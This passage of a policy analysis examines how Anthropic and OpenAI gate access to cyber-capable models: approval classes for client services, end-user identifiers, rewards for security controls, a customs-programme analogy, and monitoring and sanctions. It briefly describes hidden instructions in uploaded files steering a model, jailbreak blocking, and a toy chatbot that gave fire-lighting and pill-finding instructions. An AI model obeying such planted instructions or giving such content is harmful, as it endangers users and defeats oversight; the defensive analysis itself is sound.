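Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers only internal use, which means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug hunting also counts as internal, but the same work done for a client does not. A customer needs this approval before it can apply to serve others. Anthropic sorts external services and products into three classes.

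In a managed service, the customer's staff use Claude to do security work for a client. The client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.

In a constrained product, clients use software that the customer built for defensive work. They still cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but Anthropic's definition does not require a person to review each result. Anthropic accepts these products only for Defense Access, its least demanding tier, and only if it can retain the data.

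Every other product for clients is unconstrained, including any that lets them prompt the model. Anthropic is not yet taking applications for these.

For the two open classes, an applicant registers the offering in Anthropic's portal, explains how it works and what clients receive, names a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accepts a partner addendum. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A customer that serves clients without this approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose all access.

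Both open classes depend on judgements that no one can make from a form alone. An employee who approves 200 reports a day isn't really reviewing them, so Anthropic could ask a managed service how often its staff correct or withhold what the model wrote. A penetration-test report may also legitimately contain a working exploit, which gives the client something dangerous even though the client never prompted the model. The service should hand over the exploit only if the client needs it, for example to check that a fix works.

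For constrained products, it is hard to define what counts as directing the model, because a client can hide instructions in an uploaded file, and so can an attacker who planted the file on the client's computer. Limiting the model's output as well as its input helps, since an exploit can fit in a free-text box labelled "recommended fix" but not in a field that accepts only one of five priority levels.

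Rules against passing on access can also stop people from passing on warnings. Anthropic initially restricted what Glasswing partners could say about the threats they found. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected to any contract that would stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 18 May that Mythos users could share information with others exposed to similar flaws. This was the right correction, because a flaw in one hospital's software probably exists in many hospitals that will never be approved to use the model.

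### OpenAI's ban and its partner programme

OpenAI allows no external use under an ordinary Daybreak approval. Customers may not resell their access, embed it in a product or relay other people's requests through it. If they want to serve clients, OpenAI directs them to a separate partner programme.

OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 partners in August, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. Partners can get Daybreak Blue or Red, but access to the models stays with the partner. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways to take part. A partner can build approved capabilities into a product with bounded workflows and curated outputs, or run a managed service in which its trained staff operate the model and the client receives the outcome.

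These are close to the two classes that Anthropic has opened. But Anthropic keeps its offensive tiers out of clients' products, while OpenAI lists Cisco as testing both Blue and Red inside scanners that look for hidden threats in AI agents' add-ons. If a flaw in such a scanner let users steer the model, they might also gain access to the offensive capabilities.

OpenAI's requirements are also harder to find out. Safeguards can include identity checks, agreed limits on testing, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) points out that no fixed set applies to everyone, so a client has to check its contract to learn which ones it gets. A company that wants to become a partner fills in a form, and OpenAI gets in touch if it likes the proposed workflow. Negotiating each case lets OpenAI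 fit the safeguards to the work, but a small firm can't judge its chances before it builds anything, as it can by reading Anthropic's criteria.

### Contracts and end-user identifiers

The developer has no contract with end users, so it has to impose duties on them through the customer. OpenAI makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, including what end users do through a customer's product. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that person, and can act itself if the customer is slow to do so.

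Contracts differ in how far they hold customers responsible for their end users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (13 November 2026) require a customer to ensure that its end users use the API only as the documentation allows. An older set of Anthropic's terms, for customers on Amazon's cloud, required "reasonable efforts" to make end users follow the usage policy. Under OpenAI's wording, a customer is in breach whenever an end user breaks this rule, however careful the customer was. A duty of reasonable effort suits certification better, because an assessor can check beforehand whether the customer's own terms ban misuse, let the customer suspend users, and require users to report a stolen login.

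A contract is of little use if nobody can tell which end user broke it. An end-user identifier solves this by attaching to each request a code that stays the same for one person. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells customers to make the code by hashing an email address or internal user number, which turns it into a string of characters that does not reveal the original. (Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches, so a careful customer would mix in a secret value first.)

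The identifier lets the developer act against one person. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation sends no identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access to certain models because of suspicious cyber activity. If it does send them, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers can also send identifiers through its gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

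Identifiers have weaknesses, though. A blocked user can come back with a new email address, so OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* accepts a session identifier, which an abuser can probably replace by starting another session. Mistaken blocks are also hard to undo, because OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. And the developer has to trust the customer to assign identifiers honestly, since a customer misusing the model could invent a new "user" for every request.

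OpenAI recommends that customers send an identifier for each user, but does not require it. This is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, because the risk of losing their whole account already gives customers a reason to send identifiers. A customer whose certified product gives several people access to dangerous capabilities should have to send identifiers and require each person to log in.

### Separate projects and cloud accounts

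A customer that does both internal security work and client work has to keep the two apart. OpenAI tells such customers to turn Daybreak on only for internal API projects, and Anthropic's workspaces serve the same purpose. This separation prevents a client's request from reaching the relaxed safeguards by accident, but an employee can still paste a client's question into the internal workspace. The developer therefore needs to watch for internal projects whose traffic looks like a service for clients.

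Access is harder to trace when a customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic requires the customer to link each cloud account to its approved organisation, up to a limit of 10 Google projects or Amazon accounts. Without these links, Anthropic could not tell which cloud traffic belonged to a company it had approved.

Linking doesn't guarantee that the developer can see what a customer does. Under its older terms for Amazon's cloud, Anthropic received the volume of use and notices of harmful content, but not the customer's text. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires people to be able to review automated safety alerts. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't support this yet, so for now only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model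 and location. A certificate should name the platforms it covers, because the same customer can be much easier to monitor on one than on another.

Anthropic also lets customers use Defense Access and Red Team Access through some third-party platforms built on Claude. The platform's user applies to Anthropic and links its own account, so the person writing the prompts belongs to an organisation that Anthropic has checked. This removes much of the danger of an open-ended product.

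### The example firm and 20 hospitals

Suppose the example firm has Defense Access and wants to offer vulnerability triage to 20 hospitals. Each hospital's scanners report 100 possible flaws a month, and the firm will use Claude to work out which are real and which to fix first. The figures for this service are invented too.

The firm starts with a managed service. Hospitals send their scan results to its staff, who run the model, check its conclusions and write a report. If each flaw takes 15 minutes to review, 2,000 flaws a month take 500 hours. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost $360,000 a year, more than the firm's $300,000 API bill. But a small hospital with no security staff benefits from a powerful model without having to guard access to it.

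If the firm lets an AI agent check flaws inside a hospital's network, someone also has to keep the agent within the limits the hospital agreed to. OpenAI advises such customers to compare each action with the approved scope before the agent takes it, pause doubtful actions for a person to decide, and block all actions whenever the review system is down.

To save on reviews, the firm could build a constrained product in which hospitals upload scan results and receive a priority and the name of a patch. Staff might then check one result in 20, at $18,000 a year. The firm would have to test whether a hidden instruction in an upload can steer the model, and some mistakes would reach hospitals without anyone noticing.

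The hospitals may then ask to question the model themselves.

| | Managed service | Constrained product | Product that hospitals can prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hospital sends | Scan results, to the firm's staff | Scan results, through a fixed form | Any question |
| What it receives | A reviewed report | A priority and a patch | The model's own answers |
| Safeguards the firm can use | Those of the tier approved for the service | Those of Defense Access | Ordinary safeguards only |
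| What Anthropic needs | Approval of the service | Approval of the product; data retention | No application open for special access |
| Main extra work for the firm | Reviewing every result | Testing inputs and outputs | Identifying and policing end users |

The firm can still sell a chatbot, as long as it runs in a workspace without special access. Anthropic's ordinary safeguards allow people to rank security alerts and patch known flaws, so the chatbot could answer many of the hospitals' questions. When it refuses to test whether a flaw is exploitable, a member of the firm's staff could take over the case under the managed service. That person would have to decide what to ask the model, because if the software forwarded the hospital's question to the special-access workspace, the hospital would be the one prompting the model.

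With five analysts at each of the 20 hospitals, the chatbot would have 100 end users. The firm should give each analyst a separate login and identifier. Otherwise, someone who stole a login could get the chatbot suspended for all 20 hospitals.

Any of these services also makes the firm a more attractive target, because it will hold a list of flaws that hospitals haven't fixed yet. If a breach did an extra $200,000 of harm to each hospital, its total cost would rise from $5 million to $9 million. The firm's $60,000 of controls would save society $180,000 a year instead of $100,000, but would still save the firm only $20,000 unless its contracts made it pay for the hospitals' losses. Anthropic is therefore right to review each new service separately. The review should cover the database of findings as well as the model access, because a thief who copied the list wouldn't need the model.

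### The advantage to developers' own products

Frontier developers also sell security products, so critics can argue that these limits protect them from competition from their own customers. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* advertises its code scanner, Claude Security, and OpenAI says its own plugin for its coding tool, Codex, is the easiest way to use Daybreak's security capabilities.

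The complaint has some force. A hospital with its own Defense Access can ask Claude directly any question the tier allows, but its analysts can't do the same through the example firm's product, even though the model, the tier and the people would be the same. They could if the product were an approved third-party platform, but Anthropic's guide to the programme gives no procedure for becoming one.

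The developers can reasonably reply that they can identify and directly monitor the people who use their own products, whereas hundreds of people they can't identify may use a customer's product through a single API key. OpenAI's partners also include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, large companies that sell security products, so it isn't shutting out everyone in the market.

That reply justifies keeping out unknown end users, but not a hospital that Anthropic has already approved, if the product sends an identifier for each analyst and Anthropic retains the data. Anthropic could open its unconstrained class to products used only by approved organisations before it can safely admit everyone else. Both companies could also publish how their own security products would fare under the rules for customers, so that a rival could see whether a restriction was there for safety.

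## Rewards for meeting the standard

Phishing-resistant logins, expiring API keys and staff reviews cost the customer money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer can make these controls worth adopting by offering something the customer values in return. OpenAI and Anthropic already reward customers who pass their checks, but the reward is almost entirely better access for security work, which is worth little to a company that only wants a reliable chatbot.

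| Reward | Status | Cost to the developer | Whom it attracts | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | In use | Training a separate model; risk of misuse | Security firms and in-house security teams | A thief gets the stronger model too |
| Fewer blocked requests | In use | Risk of misuse; staff to watch for it | People whose work the classifiers interrupt | A mistaken approval does more damage |
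| Earlier access | In use | Delayed sales to everyone else | Firms racing attackers or rivals | Customers get a model when its dangers are least understood |
| Faster review | Partly in use | Very little | Customers who apply often | Old approvals carry over to more dangerous models |
| Higher usage limits | Idea only | Scarce computing capacity | Fast-growing products | A thief can run up a larger bill |
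| Credits | In use, but not for certification | Computing, or lost sales | Small teams short of money | The customer may not notice a theft |
| Lower prices | Idea only | Lost revenue | Anyone with a large API bill | Much of the money goes to firms that were already secure |
| Indemnity | In use for copyright | Rare but large legal costs | Firms that fear being sued | Customers do what the terms list and nothing more |
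| Public listing | In use, but not for security | Almost nothing | Firms whose clients ask about security | Thieves learn whom to attack |

Higher limits and lower prices are "idea only" because neither company's published terms include them as rewards for security. For instance, Anthropic applies the same usage rules to the restricted Mythos models as to Fable, their public counterpart.

### Better access

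OpenAI began offering a stronger model as a reward in April 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that customers in the highest tiers got a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without its source code. This helps malware analysts because malware comes without its source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI wanted access to depend on a customer's identity, intended use and security, so a customer with better security could in principle get more access.

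Blocking fewer requests takes a developer almost no computing. But approving the wrong customer can lead to harm, because the classifiers that stopped every ordinary attempt in Anthropic's test did not hinder an approved red team.

Customers may have to give up some privacy in return. OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, and Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its programme without an existing exemption. A law firm that has promised clients that no outsider will store their documents might decline the reward, even if its security is excellent. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which could remove this objection.

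Early access can give a security company a head start on its competitors. Glasswing partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, about two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with some cyber requests blocked. But developers have had the least time to study the misuse of their newest models, and outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

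Faster review is the easiest reward to offer because it saves work for both the developer and the customer. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October, it said it would automatically evaluate existing members for the new models. Help Net Security reports that it also moved Glasswing members to the top tier without a new approval for the models they already used. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait. A developer can safely reuse an identity check, since a company's registration rarely changes, but it should recheck the customer's security controls before providing a more dangerous model.

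### Who would install the controls for access

Access has to be worth at least $40,000 a year to the example firm before the controls pay for themselves. Suppose fewer refusals save its staff time, which costs $60 an hour. The table compares three firms with the same costs and risks but different amounts of security work. (The hours are invented.)

| | Tests clients' security all year | Tests its own product a few times a year | Does no restricted work |
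|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that access saves | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |
| Value of access | $60,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Saving from fewer breaches | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of controls | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Net result for the firm | $20,000 gain | $37,000 loss | $40,000 loss |

The testing firm installs the controls and the other two do not. A more capable model would not change the third firm's decision, because it has no use for the one already offered. If certification also required a $15,000 audit, access would have to be worth at least $55,000 a year for a firm to join. The testing firm would still join, but its net gain would be only $5,000.

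Access rewards fail to attract ordinary product builders, but that isn't always a problem. If a firm doesn't have the restricted capability, the controls may cost society more than they save, in which case nobody should pay the firm to install them. The failure matters more when a breach of the product would itself be dangerous. A company that stores medical conversations can harm thousands of patients through a breach even if nobody has ever used its model to write an exploit. To persuade such a company to install the controls, a developer has to offer money, legal protection or more sales.

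### Credits and lower prices

In April, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, which customers use instead of cash to pay for the model. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research software flaws. OpenAI said it wanted more teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that the company was offering defenders $1 billion in credits, 100 times the April amount.

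Anthropic set up a $35 million credit fund in August, after donating $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. It said the credits would go to organisations that patch flaws in widely used open-source projects, automate scanning and patching, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The fund began with a few large grants. The Next Web (2026) argued that the fund addressed the real bottleneck, since Glasswing's models had found 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

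Both companies paid for useful work rather than account security. A team can be excellent at fixing other people's software and still leave its own API key in a public file. A developer could easily require recipients to meet the security standard before receiving any credits. Recipients would have little reason to object, because they would otherwise have to pay for the usage themselves.

The example firm's gap is $40,000 a year, so $10 million would close it for 250 similar firms for one year, and $35 million would close it for 875. Anthropic has offered $25,000 in free credits to start-ups backed by the Anthology Fund, which it set up with the investment firm Menlo Ventures. A one-time grant of that size would leave the example firm $15,000 short in the first year and $40,000 short each year after.

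A credit may also be worth less to the customer than its face value. If the example firm uses $40,000 of credits to pay part of its existing bill, it saves $40,000 and the developer loses $40,000 of revenue. If the firm can only spend the credits on extra requests, which it values at half price, it needs $80,000 of credits to get the same benefit. Those requests might cost the developer only $30,000 in computing, so extra usage can be cheaper for the developer when the customer has a use for it. Credits also make theft harder to notice. The software architect who lost $25,000 found out from his bill, but a customer with a large free balance may not get a bill until the thief has used up the balance.

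A price cut is simpler. The example firm spends $300,000 a year, so a discount of about 13% would be worth $40,000. A customer that spends $30,000 and needs the same controls could not save that much even if the developer charged it nothing. A percentage discount therefore works best for large customers, which can usually afford security without a discount.

The developer would also have to give the discount to customers who were already secure. If six of ten similar firms had the controls before the scheme began, giving all ten the discount would cost $400,000 a year and persuade only the other four to adopt them. That is $100,000 for each firm persuaded, which is more than the $80,000 that outsiders save when a firm adopts the controls. Society does not lose the whole $100,000, because discounts move money from one company to another, but the developer does, and the outsiders who benefit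 don't reimburse it. A developer acting in its own interest is unlikely to offer the discount unless insecure customers cost it a lot in unpaid bills, investigations and bad publicity.

Money spent on making the controls cheaper could go further than money spent on rewards. If better tools and free help with setup cut the cost of the controls from $60,000 to $45,000, the reward needed would fall from $40,000 to $25,000. Less of the money would be wasted on firms that are already secure, because they would gain little from help with the initial setup.

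### Microsoft's copyright indemnity

Microsoft offers an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal losses, to customers who build products on its Azure OpenAI Service. If a copyright owner sues over the model's output, Microsoft will defend the customer and pay any adverse judgment, provided the customer has put the required safeguards in place.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions as of April 2026. The product must include a standing instruction telling the model not to infringe copyright. The customer must test whether the product reproduces other people's material, deal with any significant continuing problem, and keep a report of the results. Products that generate open-ended text must also block protected text and attempts to get round the model's safeguards (jailbreaks). Products that generate code must either block protected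 code or label it. If they label it, the customer must comply with the licence on any code that leads to a claim.

Microsoft doesn't check any of this in advance. A customer must prove that it complied, and hand over the test report, only when it asks Microsoft to defend a claim. This keeps the scheme cheap, because Microsoft examines only the few customers who get sued. The others still have a reason to keep good records, since a customer who can't find its report may have to pay for its own defence. When Microsoft adds a condition for an existing service, customers have six months to meet it.

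The weakness is that a customer may wrongly believe it is covered, and neither side will find out until there is a lawsuit. The promise also doesn't cover everything. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of an AI-generated logo that happens to resemble a registered trademark.

Frontier developers could make a similar promise to protect customers from lawsuits over security, but customers would value it less than protection from copyright lawsuits. A copyright owner can usually tell whose product copied a book, but the victim of an attack that used a stolen API key will rarely find out whose key it was, so customers have little fear of being sued.

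A developer could instead promise to cover the customer's own losses from a breach. The example firm now expects to lose $40,000 a year, which good controls would reduce to $20,000. If the developer covered that remaining $20,000, the firm would save the full $40,000 but spend $60,000 on controls, leaving it $20,000 worse off. The firm would also have less reason to protect anything the conditions didn't mention, so the developer would have to update them as attacks changed.

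### Trusted traders in customs

For more than two decades, customs agencies have offered companies faster treatment in return for better security. The United States started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) in November 2001. Importers, transport firms and foreign manufacturers join voluntarily and pay no fee. They must meet minimum standards for things like locks, staff screening and computer security, and let officials check that they do. The customs agency promises members fewer inspections and faster lanes at the border, and it may lower their risk scores further as they move up through three tiers.

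The programme had almost 11,000 members, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. By the programme's own figures, its members brought in more than half of US cargo imports by value in the 2023 fiscal year. It costs the government $40.5 million a year, or about $3,700 per member. Fewer inspections are an attractive kind of reward because they save the certifier work, leaving officials more time for riskier cargo.

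Members became more likely to see a net benefit over time. In a 2007 survey, 33% said the benefits outweighed the costs. *Balancing Supply Chain Security and Economic Efficiency* (2022) reports a larger survey from 2010, in which 30.2% of companies in their first year saw a net benefit, compared with 47.7% of those certified for more than five years. By 2020 the overall share had reached 51%, according to Gina, Farrelly and colleagues (2021) in *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program*. These surveys probably make the programme look better than it was, because they asked only members and so missed companies that had joined, gained nothing and left.

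It is much less clear whether members got the reduction in inspections they were promised. FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* reports a survey in which 39% of companies said their inspections had fallen and 53% saw no change. Officials counted the 53% as a success too, because total inspections had quadrupled since 2001. But a company with a clean record might have avoided the extra inspections without joining. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) found that the customs agency could not tell how far members were getting the benefits because its data were unreliable. A few years later, the agency could not provide the inspection data that Gina and colleagues asked for.

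Many members seem to have stayed because their own customers expected it. Business partners' expectations or contracts were at least a very important reason for taking part, according to 75% of highway carriers and 71% of foreign manufacturers. Of the members who could estimate how much business they would lose by leaving, 56% put it at a tenth or more. Importers cared most about inspections and were the least likely to expect a large loss of business. Only 46% of them said the benefits outweighed the costs, compared with 64% of foreign manufacturers.

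This suggests how a developer could persuade ordinary product builders to get certified. If hospitals refused to buy a chatbot from an uncertified supplier, the supplier would want the certificate even if it had no interest in a stronger model. If the example firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, $200,000 of new sales a year would pay for the controls. The developer would need to publish what its certificate covers and let buyers confirm who holds one, which costs very little.

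Some companies already advertise their approval. Elisity, which sells software that divides networks into small protected zones, advertises that it is a verified participant in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and the first company in its field to say so. Anthropic also has a directory of consulting firms for its customers, but it ranks the firms by what they have built and delivered with Claude. A buyer could easily mistake a high rank for a sign of good security, so a developer that also lists customers certified for secure use should keep the two lists separate.

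A developer should also measure the reward it gives certified customers, which the customs agency failed to do for its members. More than half of the CTPAT members surveyed said they had serious trouble showing their executives that membership was worthwhile. A developer could count the requests that standard safeguards would have blocked and send each certified customer a monthly total. A security manager who could cite 400 avoided interruptions, for example, would find it easier to justify certification to executives, and a customer with a total of zero would learn that it didn't need the access.

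### Why certified accounts attract thieves

Fewer inspections also help smugglers. Gina and colleagues mention a concern that criminals might target the most trusted importers because officials look at their cargo less closely. They respond that every shipment is still reviewed in some way, although for many shipments the review covers only the documents.

GAO found that 480 members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents from 2020 to 2024, roughly 1% of all those recorded. That share is low for companies that handle half the country's imports by value, but this may be partly because officials inspect their cargo less. The comparison is also uneven because express delivery firms accounted for 81% of all incidents. The number involving members rose fourfold in 2024, around the time officials began recording more kinds of seizure. These figures don't show whether smugglers prefer members'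 cargo. To find out, officials would have to inspect a random sample of shipments from members and non-members at the same rate.

Abuse of trusted status is more dangerous with AI models than in customs because the reward itself can be used in an attack. A smuggler who hides drugs in a trusted importer's container gets past an inspection, but someone who steals an approved red team's login gets a model that will write exploits.

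The example firm shows how this can cancel out the benefit of better security. Before certification, the firm has no controls and no restricted access, so a breach costs it $1 million and other people $1 million. Certification halves the chance of a breach but raises the cost to others of each breach to $4 million.

| | Uncertified | Certified, with restricted access | Certified, and thieves try harder |
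|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a breach | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Cost of a breach to everyone | $2 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $80,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of controls | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total cost per year | $80,000 | $160,000 | $210,000 |

Certifying the firm makes society $80,000 a year worse off if the firm does nothing useful with the access. If thieves notice that the account has become more valuable and attack it 50% more often, the access has to produce $130,000 of benefit a year to break even. A team that fixes flaws in hospital software could easily produce that much, but a team that wants the access just in case could not. Developers should therefore give restricted access only to customers who need it, not as a general reward for good security.

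Anthropic tells customers who hold more than one tier to treat each grant "like any other privileged access" and to give the highest tier only to the small group whose work is still blocked in the tier below. A developer can also reward customers with a model's results instead of direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but doesn't let the user prompt the model. An attacker who broke into a customer's account could read the list and might scan other code, but could not prompt Mythos to write an exploit.

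Ordinary product builders are easier to reward safely, because a discount or an extra sale gives a thief no new capability. The main risk is that publicity draws thieves' attention to them. OpenAI named 17 companies that had joined its cyber programme by mid-April, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. Thieves already know that large banks are worth attacking, but they may never have heard of a 40-person firm until it announces that it has special access. A public register could let buyers look up a supplier by name and confirm that it meets the security standard, without publishing the full list or showing the supplier's access tier.

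## Monitoring, suspension and removal

A certified customer can later drop a security control, have an API key stolen or start misusing the model. The developer therefore has to keep monitoring customers after approval and decide how to respond when something looks wrong. Its logs can show dangerous requests but provide little evidence of whether a customer told the truth about its laptops and staff.

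### What developers record and what starts a review

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. Some customers get approval to keep their text out of the logs, and then become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

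On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping 30 days of text from business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those that had zero data retention. According to The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026), Anthropic's staff can open a conversation only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads it with tools that block copying and export, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

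OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how the company finds possible violations through classifiers, blocklists and other automated systems, and through reports from users and outsiders. Staff may then review what the systems flagged. When choosing a sanction, OpenAI considers the law, how serious the violation was and whether the customer has broken the rules before.

A logging system can also fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and left out a setting, so some of the audit logs for its API platform stopped recording events. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI found out in February 2026, when customers complained. OpenAI uses different logs to detect misuse, but those could fail in the same way. A developer can catch such failures by regularly sending itself test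 requests that should be flagged and checking that they are.

### From a delayed answer to the police

Neither company publishes a single ladder of sanctions, but their terms can be put together into one.

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check | The answer arrives late or not at all | OpenAI runs more automated checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests |
| Warning | The customer gets an error and an email | OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests |
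| Reduced access | The customer loses one model or a special tier | OpenAI stops access to GPT-5 if those requests continue, usually after seven days; Anthropic may narrow a customer's cyber access |
| Suspension | Access stops until someone fixes or reviews the problem | OpenAI temporarily revokes access to certain models over suspicious cyber activity |
| Removal | The developer ends the special access or closes the account | Anthropic can remove a customer that serves clients without approval |
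| Referral | The developer tells the authorities | Both companies do this in some cases |

The first step is an extra safety check. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Users can report a mistaken block, but OpenAI warns that doing so does not immediately lift checks on the account.

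OpenAI usually allows a customer seven days after a warning. This makes sense when the customer's end users keep asking a chatbot for something forbidden, because the customer needs time to find and block them. But seven days would be far too long for a stolen key, since a thief can make half a million calls in a working day.

The most severe penalty is a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company will revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that warrants one. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts, try to stop them opening new ones, and contact law enforcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case from its September 2026 threat report, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

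Some sanctions are automatic. If a customer exceeds the user cap for Anthropic's Red Team or Specialized Access by even one person, the special access stops in every workspace. The customer can reverse this within minutes, but the rule is harsher than it needs to be. Administrators count towards the cap, so appointing one more could cut off a red team in the middle of a test. Anthropic could instead refuse to add the extra person and leave everyone else's access unchanged.

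Other sanctions depend on judgement. If Anthropic sees a customer breaking its policies, it may review, narrow or withdraw the special access "in our sole discretion". Formally, this power depends on a violation, but Anthropic alone decides whether one has occurred. Developers need room to act against misuse they did not foresee when writing the rules, but a customer about to spend $60,000 on controls will want to know how the developer is likely to use that discretion.

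### Monitoring confidential work

The strongest case for keeping logs is that many attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. An attacker might use one account to ask how a network protocol works, another to list the machines on a network and a third to write a program that tries passwords. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a developer has to store text for a meaningful period to connect such requests across sessions and accounts. It adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal traffic.

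Customers who object to another company storing their prompts often have good reasons. Law firms hold privileged documents and drug companies hold safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. Many businesses would also have to notify their own clients and change contracts before the data could be stored. And a month of prompts from thousands of companies would be valuable to thieves.

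Anthropic's cyber programme still requires members without an exemption to accept data retention, but both companies have designed arrangements that keep more of the customer's text private.

| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | What the developer's staff see | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default logs | With OpenAI | Text they review after a flag | Standard |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic | Flagged conversations, or those a customer asks them to read | Required for Fable and Mythos models without an exemption |
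| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review | Not yet generally available in early December 2026 |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert | An option by November 2026, for approved customers |

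Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of the customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026, and promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready.

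A regulated firm would then have to use its own staff to review the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If the example firm received 50 alerts a week and each took 15 minutes, the work would cost $39,000 a year at $60 an hour. A large bank already has people who do this, but a small firm might be better off letting the developer read its flagged text.

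This system works best when the customer is the victim. A bank would want to know if an employee was misusing its account or someone had stolen its credentials, and it could investigate more thoroughly than Anthropic could. If the customer itself is planning an attack, the flag goes to the attacker. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement what would happen to a customer that ignored the flags.

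OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a signal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the system on 19 August. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide on a sanction. The customer can look up the requests in its own records and choose whether to show them to OpenAI in an appeal.

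The system has moved beyond the preview. By the end of November, OpenAI was telling approved customers that any project using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must have the system set up.

An alert's category and severity are of little use for judging a certified red team. The team's authorised work consists of attacks, so a severe cyber alert could come from routine testing or a stolen login. OpenAI would have to ask the customer what happened and rely on its answer, or suspend it without knowing. For the offensive tiers, the developer should at least be able to compare an alert with the dates and targets of the customer's registered tests. Those details would reveal something about the customer's clients, but much less than the full text would.

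OpenAI has also reserved the right, which it calls Safety Retention, to end zero data retention for a particular customer and model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing first, and its staff may then read text that classifiers flag. The notice will alert a customer who is misusing the model, and OpenAI cannot recover text that it never kept. Safety Retention is still a sensible compromise, because it lets OpenAI look more closely at the few customers it is worried about while the rest keep their privacy.

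### The FoloToy case

OpenAI's suspension of a toy maker in November 2025 shows that a developer can miss a problem that passes through its own servers. FoloToy sold a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. Researchers from the consumer group PIRG held long conversations with it. According to Landymore, the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire, told them where to find pills and discussed sexual fetishes at length. OpenAI then said it had blocked FoloToy from its products.

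When PIRG published its next report in March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy might be lying about which model it uses, have opened an account under another name, or be using an open-weight model that OpenAI can't switch off. It could also have been buying access through another company. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy.

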